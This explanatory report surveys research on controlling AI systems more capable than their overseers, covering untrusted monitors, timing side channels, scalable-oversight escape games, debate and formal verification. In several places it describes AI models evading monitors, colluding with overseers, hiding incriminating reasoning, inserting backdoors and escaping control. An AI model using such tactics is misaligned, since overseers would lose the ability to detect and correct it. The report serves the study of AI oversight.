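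The agent could pass information to another team's program by varying how long its own jobs take. An administrator who has never heard of this method wouldn't block it, and a monitor that reads commands would detect only ordinary jobs. Security researchers know about such signals, so this isn't a superhuman strategy, but it would work like one against overseers who don't know about them.

Carlsmith concludes that blocking superhuman strategies will probably take superhuman help, to anticipate them or catch them in progress. People could build that help from weaker or more specialised AI systems, perhaps with some human work, instead of relying on the AI they are trying to restrict. He calls such help "trusted" if people can assume that the helper isn't scheming against them, as they can with very weak models. A second copy of the overseen AI would be "untrusted", because it might deliberately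 approve the first copy's bad actions.

Planted errors are a less reliable test of an untrusted overseer than of a human reviewer, because an overseer that can tell them from real errors could flag only the planted ones. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted help against a superintelligence "extremely dicey", because the superintelligence may have superhuman strategies for colluding with its overseer.

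Carlsmith is more hopeful about AI systems of roughly human ability. If people can detect every strategy such a system could devise, the problem of superhuman strategies disappears, though reviewers may still be too few or too slow. But an AI's abilities may be uneven, so a system that is mediocre at planning could still be far better at hacking than any of its overseers. He also thinks imperfect restrictions are useful even against a superintelligence, because an AI has less reason to attempt something that will probably fail. By that stage, though, he expects people to also need a mature science of shaping AI motivations.

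### When checking is easier than producing

Overseers may be able to supervise a more capable system when checking its work takes less ability than producing it. Checking is often easier because the producer may have to search through thousands of possibilities, while the checker looks at only one.

A formal proof is the clearest example of work that can be checked by something less capable than its author. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a short program can check the whole proof, even if it took a brilliant mathematician ten years to find. The program doesn't need to understand why the proof works, and the author's persuasiveness can't affect the result because the program checks only the steps.

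Long-term policies are hard for overseers to check. Suppose an AI proposes a pension reform meant to produce benefits over thirty years. Its effects depend on birth rates, wages and what later governments do, and no fixed rule shows whether the plan will lead to the promised result. To check it, a reviewer has to make her own forecast, which is much of the work of designing a policy. Waiting thirty years wouldn't fully settle the matter either, because nobody would see what a different reform would have achieved.

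Most of the agent's work falls between these cases. The engineer can measure whether the new program is faster, but whether its design will cause trouble in three years is more like the pension question.

In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make overseeing agents more like checking a proof. A language model breaks the user's instructions into simple conditions and extracts the relevant facts from the record of the agent's run. A logic solver then determines whether the facts meet the conditions. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day the flight arrives. The solver finds that the $750 the agent spent is within budget, but that the dates don't match, because the hotel booking starts on 15 March and the flight arrives on 16 March.

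Zhou and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI judges on 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs at each of four agent sizes. As the agents grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the ordinary judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% to 62–71%. With the solver, accuracy stayed at 91–96%, even when the judge was the smallest model and the agent the largest.

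The benefit was smaller on complicated errands such as food delivery and travel, where accuracy with the solver ranged from 64% to 82%. Accuracy here means agreement with answers chosen by a vote among three leading AI models.

Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model's translation between ordinary language and formal terms. In their Paris example, the user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the formal translation only requires it to start no earlier than that. A booking that starts a week after the flight would pass without any error by the solver. A proof guarantees that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether the statement matches what people wanted.

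### Oversight games between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures how oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and system grows. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to escape it.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

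1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Equally rated players each have a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent has about a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability.

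| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rose | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Judges improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Both roles improved, Houdinis much faster | 10.0% |
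| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Guards improved, Houdinis stayed roughly level | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

The success rates for nested oversight are estimates, not observed game results. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each step. Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continue and chose the number of steps that gives the highest overall rate.

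More oversight steps don't always help. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 400 points above the first overseer. If the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage over equally able Houdinis, one step has a 50% chance of success. Two steps of 200 points have a 76% chance each, so the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three equal steps, the overall chance falls to 56%. If Guards have no advantage, the chance is 9% with one step and 6% with two. A company that wants to use nested oversight should therefore first find tasks that favour the overseer.

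Even a high success rate may not be enough if people have to repeat the oversight process. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure means losing control permanently, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. If each repetition has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of keeping control drops to about half after 69 repetitions (0.99^69 ≈ 0.50).

These numbers are better as an illustration than as a forecast. The models dated from early 2025, they deceived because they were instructed to, and real oversight steps may not be independent. In Backdoor Code, the stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger model was no more likely to get it past the Guard. The low oversight success rate in that game therefore reflects improvement in programming more than in concealment.

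It is also unclear whether the gap itself makes oversight fail. When researchers swap in a weaker judge, they both lower the judge's own ability and widen the gap. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) explains that separating the two effects requires comparing different judges at similar gaps. If the judge's own ability is decisive, the company can improve oversight by buying a better judge, even if its agent improves just as fast.

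### People judging stronger models

More recent experiments have used human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for opposite answers. Others questioned a single copy, which argued for one answer whether or not that answer was right.

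Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This supports having the software company's board ask a second AI for advice, at least if the second AI argues against the first.

The judges improved, but they may still have done no better than chance after the debate. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the plausible range for their accuracy at roughly 48% to 68%. The judges also started about ten points below the people with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve.

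Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident voters. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also helped in deciding which judgements to trust. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of the total.

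Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites the possible explanation that debate between models without special training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers. The paper also reports that using debate during training can keep a judge from becoming easier to fool.

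People advised by a stronger model sometimes accept its advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61% of participants who saw a model's suggestion adopted it when it was wrong. In the lie-detection study *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people with access to a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time, because they overrode it too often. Telling overseers to trust AI more would reduce the second kind of mistake but increase the first. Overseers need to know when the model is wrong, and a capability gap makes that hard to see.

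None of these methods has a track record in ordinary use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Companies do apply other safeguards to running agents, including the monitors described earlier.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many of those monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. This helps weaker overseers, because a plan that is hard to infer from a list of commands may be obvious if the model has written it down.

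In September 2026, OpenAI said that this source of evidence had become less reliable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could be because Astra misbehaves less or because its misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

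Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts were alarmed by a design feature of Astra, mainly because other companies might copy it and take it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard. Such a standard would be a strategic control that preserves a tactical one, the monitoring of a model's reasoning.

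### What one record can't show

Some failures of oversight would remain even if the monitor were more capable than the system. If an agent gives a customer somebody else's delivery address, and the address looks normal, no monitor could tell from the conversation alone that it is wrong. Similarly, no single run can show whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, because that requires comparing two runs.

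Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a classical bound to monitors that see one record at a time. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of bad runs that a monitor blocks and the share of good runs that it approves. For any such monitor, however capable,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV,

where TV measures how different the records of good and bad runs are. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. At a TV of 0.2, for example, the best possible monitor scores 60%.

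Xu tested nine models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4. When TV was 0, they scored about 50%, the best possible result. When TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Telling the models what to check closed most of the gap. More capable models didn't clearly do better, though a test of nine models could have detected only a strong relationship between capability and score.

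Models scored 50.4% when they imagined a second run for comparison, and 90.0% when Xu actually ran the request again under changed conditions and gave them a rule for comparing the results. The company could therefore learn more from a second run than from a smarter monitor, but only if it knows which difference to look for.

A model by Engels and colleagues predicts how oversight gets worse as the capability gap between a system and its overseer widens. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contrasts this with facts that an overseer cannot certify however small the gap is.

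### No general test for harmful programs

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because no general procedure can decide whether a program will harm people. They build on Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

1. Suppose a perfect checker exists. Given any program and input, it always correctly answers whether running them will harm people.
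2. Take any program *T* with an input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if and only if *T* finishes.
5. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether *T* finishes. Since *T* could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So the perfect checker can't exist.

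The proof is sound, but it applies to a checker that must answer correctly about every possible program. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful action available. They also count a containment method as successful only if it stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise.

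An overseer can accept a less demanding standard, such as approving a program only if she has a proof that it is safe. If the proofs and her definition of harm are correct, she would never approve a harmful program, though she would block many harmless ones. She could refuse to run the program in step 3 because it contains a harmful instruction, without needing to know whether *T* finishes.

Undecidability over all programs also doesn't prevent people from verifying a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure identifies them. For one small size, researchers found the likely champion in 1989, but about 40 programs were still unresolved in 2016. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case in 2024 with a computer-checked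 proof. This took decades, even though the programs are vastly simpler than any AI.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that engineers can formally verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but it is a claim about what people need from AI, and the theorem doesn't establish it. Developers could also design a system to be verifiable, so that nobody has to analyse an arbitrary program.

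### The claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* that no method can give people full control of advanced AI. He defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He believes this problem has no solution and that people can at best hope to make AI safer, but not completely safe.

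Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there should also work on simpler systems. But people may be able to control many weaker systems even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence. He agrees that some kinds of control are probably possible in some situations, and that people can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe.

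Yampolskiy's case rests partly on the burden of proof. He notes that nobody has rigorously shown that the control problem is solvable, although computer scientists often check that a problem isn't impossible before trying to solve it. The lack of a proof is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make control impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach that anyone will ever think of.

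The argument also depends on how much safety is enough. Yampolskiy holds that partial safety doesn't exist when human survival is at stake. If so, showing that perfect control is impossible would be enough to show that no control is worth having. But a control that cuts the chance of a disaster from 20% to 2% is worth having, even though 2% may still be far too high to justify building the system. His conclusion is therefore more persuasive as a reason not to build a superintelligence than to give up on controlling one that exists.

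### Requisite variety

The law of requisite variety, which the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, limits how many different disturbances a controller can cope with. It applies to thermostats as much as to AI. Suppose there are *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses, and that any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then the controller cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*.

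For example, suppose the agent's changes can raise the load on the company's servers by 1 to 12 units. The engineer can switch on one, two, three or four spare machines, each of which absorbs one unit. She can bring a rise of 1 to 4 units down to zero. To keep the other results as uniform as possible, she can hold rises of 5 to 8 units at 4, and rises of 9 to 12 units at 8. That leaves three different outcomes (12/4), and using the same four responses more cleverly wouldn't reduce that number. She would need twelve responses to bring every rise to zero.

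The law proves only that she needs enough responses. Having twelve won't help if she chooses the wrong one or acts too late. Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of four conditions for being in control. The other three are being able to set goals, having a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and keeping lower-level goals aligned with higher ones. They interpret variety broadly, to include how often a system can intervene and whether its decision-making uses all the power it has.

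Overseers can avoid the limit by using a response that gives the same outcome for every disturbance, such as a full shutdown. If the engineer turns off the program, the extra load is zero whatever the agent did, but the customers lose the service. Overseers can also reduce the number of possible disturbances. If permissions restrict the agent to changes that add at most four units, the engineer's four responses are enough.

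### Which limits affect which controls

These limits affect a control only if it depends on the ability in question.

| Limit | Tactical controls affected | Strategic controls affected |
|---|---|---|
| People can't foresee the plan | Few directly, since a monitor may still catch it | Permissions and other limits that people set in advance |
| People can't recognise the plan under way | Approval and live monitoring | Few directly |
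| People can't judge the result | Log review | Release gates, withdrawal and decisions to renew permissions |
| One record isn't enough | Monitors that see a single run | Release gates, if their tests don't compare runs |
| The model's reasoning is hard to read | Monitors that rely on it | Release gates that use it as evidence |
| No general test for harm exists | Approval of arbitrary code | Certification of arbitrary systems before release |
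| Superintelligence is uncontrollable, if Yampolskiy is right | All checks on a superintelligence | All limits on a running superintelligence, but not a decision not to build one |
| Overseers have too few responses | Approval and monitoring | Regulation, if the regulator can only allow or ban a system |

Undecidability and requisite variety therefore apply to both classes of control. Overseers' inability to recognise a plan under way mainly weakens tactical controls, and their inability to foresee it mainly weakens strategic ones.

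A compute limit is the least vulnerable of the six example controls to a system that outperforms its overseers, because inspectors measure computing power and don't have to understand what a model is planning. But whoever sets the limit has to predict how capable a model trained with that much computing power will be. If developers later find a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, inspectors could enforce the old limit perfectly and still allow the systems it was meant to prevent.

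## What can limits built into a system's design guarantee?

A limit built into a system's design can hold no matter how capable the system is, as long as certain facts about the system and its surroundings stay true. Designers can prove that the limit follows from those facts, but somebody has to measure or assume the facts themselves. The undecidability argument doesn't rule out such proofs for a simple program.

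### A pump with a dose limit

Suppose a hospital lets an AI decide how much painkiller a pump gives a patient each hour. The AI is better at dosing than any of the staff, so nobody tries to check its reasoning. Instead, engineers put a small program called the controller between the AI and the pump. The controller cuts any dose that could raise the amount of drug in the patient's body above 10 milligrams.

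Let *x* be the amount of drug in the body just before a dose, *s* the sensor's reading and *u* the dose. The engineers assume that all the drug in the body is in the blood, where the sensor measures it to within 1 milligram, so *x* ≤ *s* + 1. The controller limits *u* to at most 9 − *s*, and allows no dose if *s* is 9 or more.

1. At the start, the body contains at most 10 milligrams.
2. If the pump gives a dose, the new total is *x* + *u* ≤ (*s* + 1) + (9 − *s*) = 10.
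3. If the pump gives nothing, the total is *x*. The body only removes drug between doses, so *x* is no higher than the total an hour earlier.
4. So if the total was at most 10 in one hour, it is at most 10 in the next, and it never exceeds 10.

The proof doesn't depend on what dose the AI requests or how capable it is. Even if a superintelligence requests 500 milligrams, the patient gets at most 9. The AI's capability matters only if it can do something besides request doses, such as recalibrate the sensor or persuade a nurse to give the patient a tablet.

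| Part of the claim | What it is | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| If the assumptions hold, the total never exceeds 10 mg | Mathematics | The proof has a mistake, or the program doesn't follow the rule |
| The sensor is accurate to 1 mg | Assumption about the sensor | It reads 3 mg too low, so the total can reach 12 mg |
| All the drug in the body is in the blood | Assumption about the body | The drug stays under the skin for hours before it reaches the blood |
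| Only the pump adds drug, in the amount the controller allows | Assumption about equipment and surroundings | A valve sticks open, or a nurse gives a tablet |
| A total above 10 mg is the harm to prevent | Specification | A patient with failing kidneys comes to harm at 6 mg |

The third row shows how badly a correct proof can mislead. If the drug takes two hours to reach the blood, the sensor reads zero at both the first and second doses, so the controller allows 9 milligrams each time, and the patient receives 18 before the sensor detects any.

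The engineers could replace an assumption with a probability. Suppose the sensor's error exceeds 1 milligram in one reading out of 100,000, independently each time. Over a year of hourly readings, the chance of at least one such error is about 8% (1 − 0.99999^8760 ≈ 0.084). Most of these errors wouldn't cause an overdose, but the guarantee no longer rules out an overdose.

### From the pump to open-ended systems

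*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes the same approach for AI in general. A "guaranteed safe" system has a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the pump example, the world model consists of the assumptions about the sensor, the body and the equipment, the specification is the 10-milligram limit, and the verifier is whatever checks the proof. The pump is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if the assumptions in the world model are true.

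Nobody has a complete model of the world, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that one isn't necessary, because the detail required depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The pump's model can leave out the weather, but it must include every future effect that bears on the specification, if possible with a conservative margin.

The reply works well for a pump. But if the software company wants a proof that its agent will never leak customer records, the model has to include every way data could leave, including a colleague copying files or a program revealing information through the timing of its jobs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such models in its research agenda but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

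Developers could train a world model instead of writing one by hand. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models, warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety. Errors in what a system observes, remembers, evaluates or does can still lead to unsafe decisions, and later updates can preserve them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that an agent could learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a program can check. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error from this simplification. Designers can allow for a known error, as the pump's engineers allowed for 1 milligram. But an agent that looks for new ways to do its job may reach situations in which nobody has measured the error.

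A specification can also fail to rule out a harm. A pump that never gives the drug satisfies the limit but leaves the patient in pain. The engineers could add a minimum dose, but then some patients would need an exception, and the exceptions would need conditions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (see below) compare this to writing laws without loopholes, and they doubt that anyone can formally separate right from wrong behaviour without listing every case. Translating ordinary wishes into formal terms was also the weak point of FormalJudge.

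Developers don't have to verify the whole system. The Singapore Consensus suggests guarantees for some of its parts. For example, an AI could put some of what it has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. But this works only for knowledge the AI can write down. The Consensus gives the example of a physicist, who can program a rocket's steering but not the process by which he recognises his mother.

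### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to replace the proof with a trustworthy estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains data and answers questions with probabilities but pursues no goals. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating, before an agent acts, the probability that the action will cause various harms. Software would block the action if the risk was too high. If the software company's agent tried to use another team's password, the guardrail would estimate how likely this was to expose customer records.

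An agent's own estimate would be suspect, since the agent may gain from a low one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to remove that motive in two ways. The first is to label the training data so that "someone claimed X" is distinct from "X is true". The predictor then treats people's statements, including statements of their goals, as evidence to explain rather than examples to imitate. The second, "consequence-invariant" training, never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. It also bars developers from choosing between two versions by comparing their errors after release, since a forecast can come true because people believed it.

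The predictor also checks each of its answers by comparing the odds of a specified harm if the system releases the answer with the odds if it withholds it. Suppose withholding leaves a 1% chance of harm and releasing raises it to 2%. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 0.7, so a system that allows a rise of at most 0.5 would withhold the answer. This check treats withholding as the safe option, but withholding would not be safe if a patient needed a dose.

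Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set amount. They group all possible predictors by how far each is from the ideal one. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

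P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. This bound holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each group is at most *CR*, so the average over all groups is also at most *CR*.

So the result depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can directly compute either in practice. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training points towards those errors. In their illustration, serious harm requires a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

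The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, so an estimate that does shouldn't reassure anyone. If 1% of predictors share the misconception that it is harmless to encourage lonely users to depend on a chatbot, it could produce all 10,000 errors, and the relevant share of predictors is then 1%. Researchers could test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by searching for them at each level of training. Finding many would refute the claim, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

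The theorem covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not human misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so even an ideal predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no hint of it.

Another gap is that individually harmless answers can together create a large risk. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system never answers, and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds by only 0.05. If the increases add up, the chance of harm ends at about 13%, though each answer was well below the threshold of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must separately check or assume that this doesn't happen, perhaps by giving the system a total risk budget.

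On harms that nobody specified, they admit that a definition of harm able to withstand an optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They answer that the definition can be imperfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor can consider several readings of it. But an agent overseen by the guardrail might still find harmful actions that none of these readings cover.

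The guardrail also has to be smart enough. Bengio considers it really important that it be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a weaker filter can't reliably block harm, while an equally capable one makes it unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal suggests an answer: society may build such agents whatever the risks, and a trustworthy guardrail would then be better than none.

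### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler hopes that people won't need a single very capable agent. In his model, general ability comes from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, and some of these services develop new ones. For the software company, one service could find the slow parts of the program, another could propose changes, a third could test them and a fourth could install them.

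Drexler's firmest claim is that a service can't reveal or use information it never received, however opaque its internal workings are. If only the service that installs changes holds the passwords, the service that proposes changes can't leak them. Developers can also limit a component's size, erase its memory between tasks and watch which services it calls. Drexler gives the example of a food-production system that starts to request services for synthesising neurotoxins.

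He is also confident that abilities far from a service's task will be "reliably absent", since training for one task discourages using resources for others. This claim is weaker, because a company that uses a general language model to test code narrows the model's task without removing its knowledge of hacking.

Services can also combine into something like an agent. Suppose the company connects its four services in a loop that keeps any change that makes the program faster. No service has a goal beyond its own task. But if one change happens to use another team's servers, the program speeds up, so the loop keeps the change and builds on it.

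Drexler acknowledges this risk. He sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems, and he calls for more research on how coupled services could come to act like an agent. He also accepts that people could use advanced services to build dangerous agents, so his approach would "mitigate but … not solve" the problem of controlling them. But he argues that developers can study stable components, learn which arrangements misbehave and have independent services criticise one another. He considers these tasks inherently easier than confining an agent that rewrites itself and may be working against its developers. This seems plausible for four services, but less so for thousands that different companies connect without seeing one another's designs.

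### Missing knowledge and enforced delay

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) for restricting what an AI knows and can do before restricting how intelligent it is. Even a brilliant system, he says, needs facts it can act on. Archimedes couldn't have discovered relativity because he lacked two thousand years of other people's results. Developers could therefore leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data and restrict what the system can look up later.

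Bostrom doubted this kind of measure because a superintelligence might infer a great deal from little evidence. Luuk replies that reasoning only produces hypotheses, which somebody has to test. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. This reply is weaker if a system can act successfully on a good guess, or if the missing fact follows from things it already knows.

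Luuk's other measure is to "put physics in the loop" by making high-impact actions wait for something slow, such as a physical key or the approval of several people. He tested the idea in a simulation in which agents make progress by finding productive experiments. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best experiment available; otherwise it picks at random. Intelligence doesn't affect how fast an experiment runs. When each experiment took 100 times as long, as it might in the physical world, even an agent that always picked the best one needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

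In the digital version without approval steps, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. With mandatory approvals, it finished 2.8 times as fast. Luuk concludes that such steps constrain superintelligent agents disproportionately, but the drop is largely arithmetic. Suppose one agent needs 10 hours and another needs 86. If approvals add 32 hours to each, the totals are 42 and 118 hours, and the ratio falls from 8.6 to 2.8, though the faster agent still finishes first.

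The simulation also assumes that no agent can get around an approval step, though a company would want to know whether one could. Luuk accepts that some purely digital actions, such as money transfers and changes to cloud accounts, could finish before anyone responds unless a physical gate blocks them. He writes that controls of this kind are "ultimately futile" if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find. But he thinks superintelligence alone doesn't make them futile, because the AI would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw before people responded.

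An enforced delay guarantees time. If a change to a power grid can't take effect until two people turn keys, no AI can make that change in a millisecond. The delay doesn't guarantee that the two people will use the time well.

### Lost usefulness and the pressure to add agency

All these designs make a system less useful. The pump sometimes withholds a safe dose, the Scientist AI declines to answer, and a model without certain knowledge can't help the researchers who need it. Luuk raises this objection to limits on intelligence, citing Bostrom's point that a severely limited system is less useful and leaves someone else to build an unlimited one. The objection also applies, to a lesser degree, to limits on knowledge and action. Luuk expects that commercial pressure will give agents more tools and erode approval steps that slow them down.

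Drexler argued in 2019 that this pressure would be fairly weak for general agents, because customers want results such as a translated document or a spacecraft design, and services can supply those. In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents. This is evidence against Drexler's forecast, though not against the design. Customers apparently value a system that can do a whole job without anyone having to coordinate separate services.

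A predictor can also become part of an agent without being changed. An engineer could write a short program that uses it to predict which of ten actions is most likely to raise profits, then carries that action out. Bengio and colleagues plan for this, and would put any agency into separate code that people can audit, with the guardrail checking each action. But their theorem doesn't cover that code, so the arrangement would need its own safety argument. It may still be safer than an ordinary agent, because people can read the code that sets the goals. LawZero, the nonprofit that develops Scientist AI under Bengio's scientific direction, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is researching agentic extensions.

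### What existed by late 2026

By late 2026, the published case for Scientist AI was mostly theoretical. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" people could build AI systems without hidden goals. LawZero described the July paper more cautiously, as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. The paper sets requirements for labelling the training data but contains no finished method for meeting them, and it leaves experimental tests to future work.

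The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. LawZero's list of research included theoretical papers and one experiment, but no results from a guardrail. In the experiment, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a passage. The models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This matters to anyone who relies on tests, but it doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would work.

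Nobody had used any of these designs to give a guarantee for an open-ended agent like the software company's. Engineers had long verified small programs like the pump's controller, and the research behind *Foundation World Models* had produced guarantees for some learned systems. Yu's survey of 163 works still found a need for measurements that connect how a model behaves with how safely the whole system operates. Luuk's results came from a simulation that he said was not an empirical model of deployed AI, and he asked other researchers to test approval steps on real agents. Drexler's report proposed a way to organise AI development but included no experiment.

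### Systems meant to surpass people at everything

Developers can't rely only on restricting capabilities if they want a system that surpasses people at everything. If they remove its ability to break into computers, people will still be better at that, and the system won't be the one they intended to build. Better techniques for restricting capabilities can't change this, because it follows from the definition of such a system.

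The developers could keep the system's abilities and limit what it can reach, as the hospital did with its pump, but those limits would have to withstand superhuman strategies. They could instead build several systems that each surpass people at only a few things.

Drexler's proposal for comprehensive AI services divides general capability among services that can each be strictly limited. He intends "comprehensive" to mean much the same as "general", so the services together could do everything a general agent could, although no single service would. The collection therefore has almost no limits, and its safety depends on which services may call which others and who may connect them.

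## What can company rules, laws and treaties guarantee?

Company rules, laws and treaties can keep people from building a dangerous system, but only if people obey them or someone can enforce them. By December 2026, Anthropic had given up a pledge to pause, the European Commission had asked AI companies for information but had not penalised any of them over safety, and no treaty capped the computing power used for training.

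### Five conditions

An institutional control needs information, a threshold, someone with authority, a sanction, and time to act before the harm is irreversible. The table applies these conditions to a regulator who may have to withdraw the software company's agent.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Information | The regulator learns that the agent has been searching for other teams' passwords |
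| Threshold | A rule determines which incidents justify withdrawal |
| Authority | She can order the withdrawal without the company's consent |
| Sanction | Ignoring her order costs the company more than obeying it |
| Time | The order takes effect before the agent does something nobody can undo |

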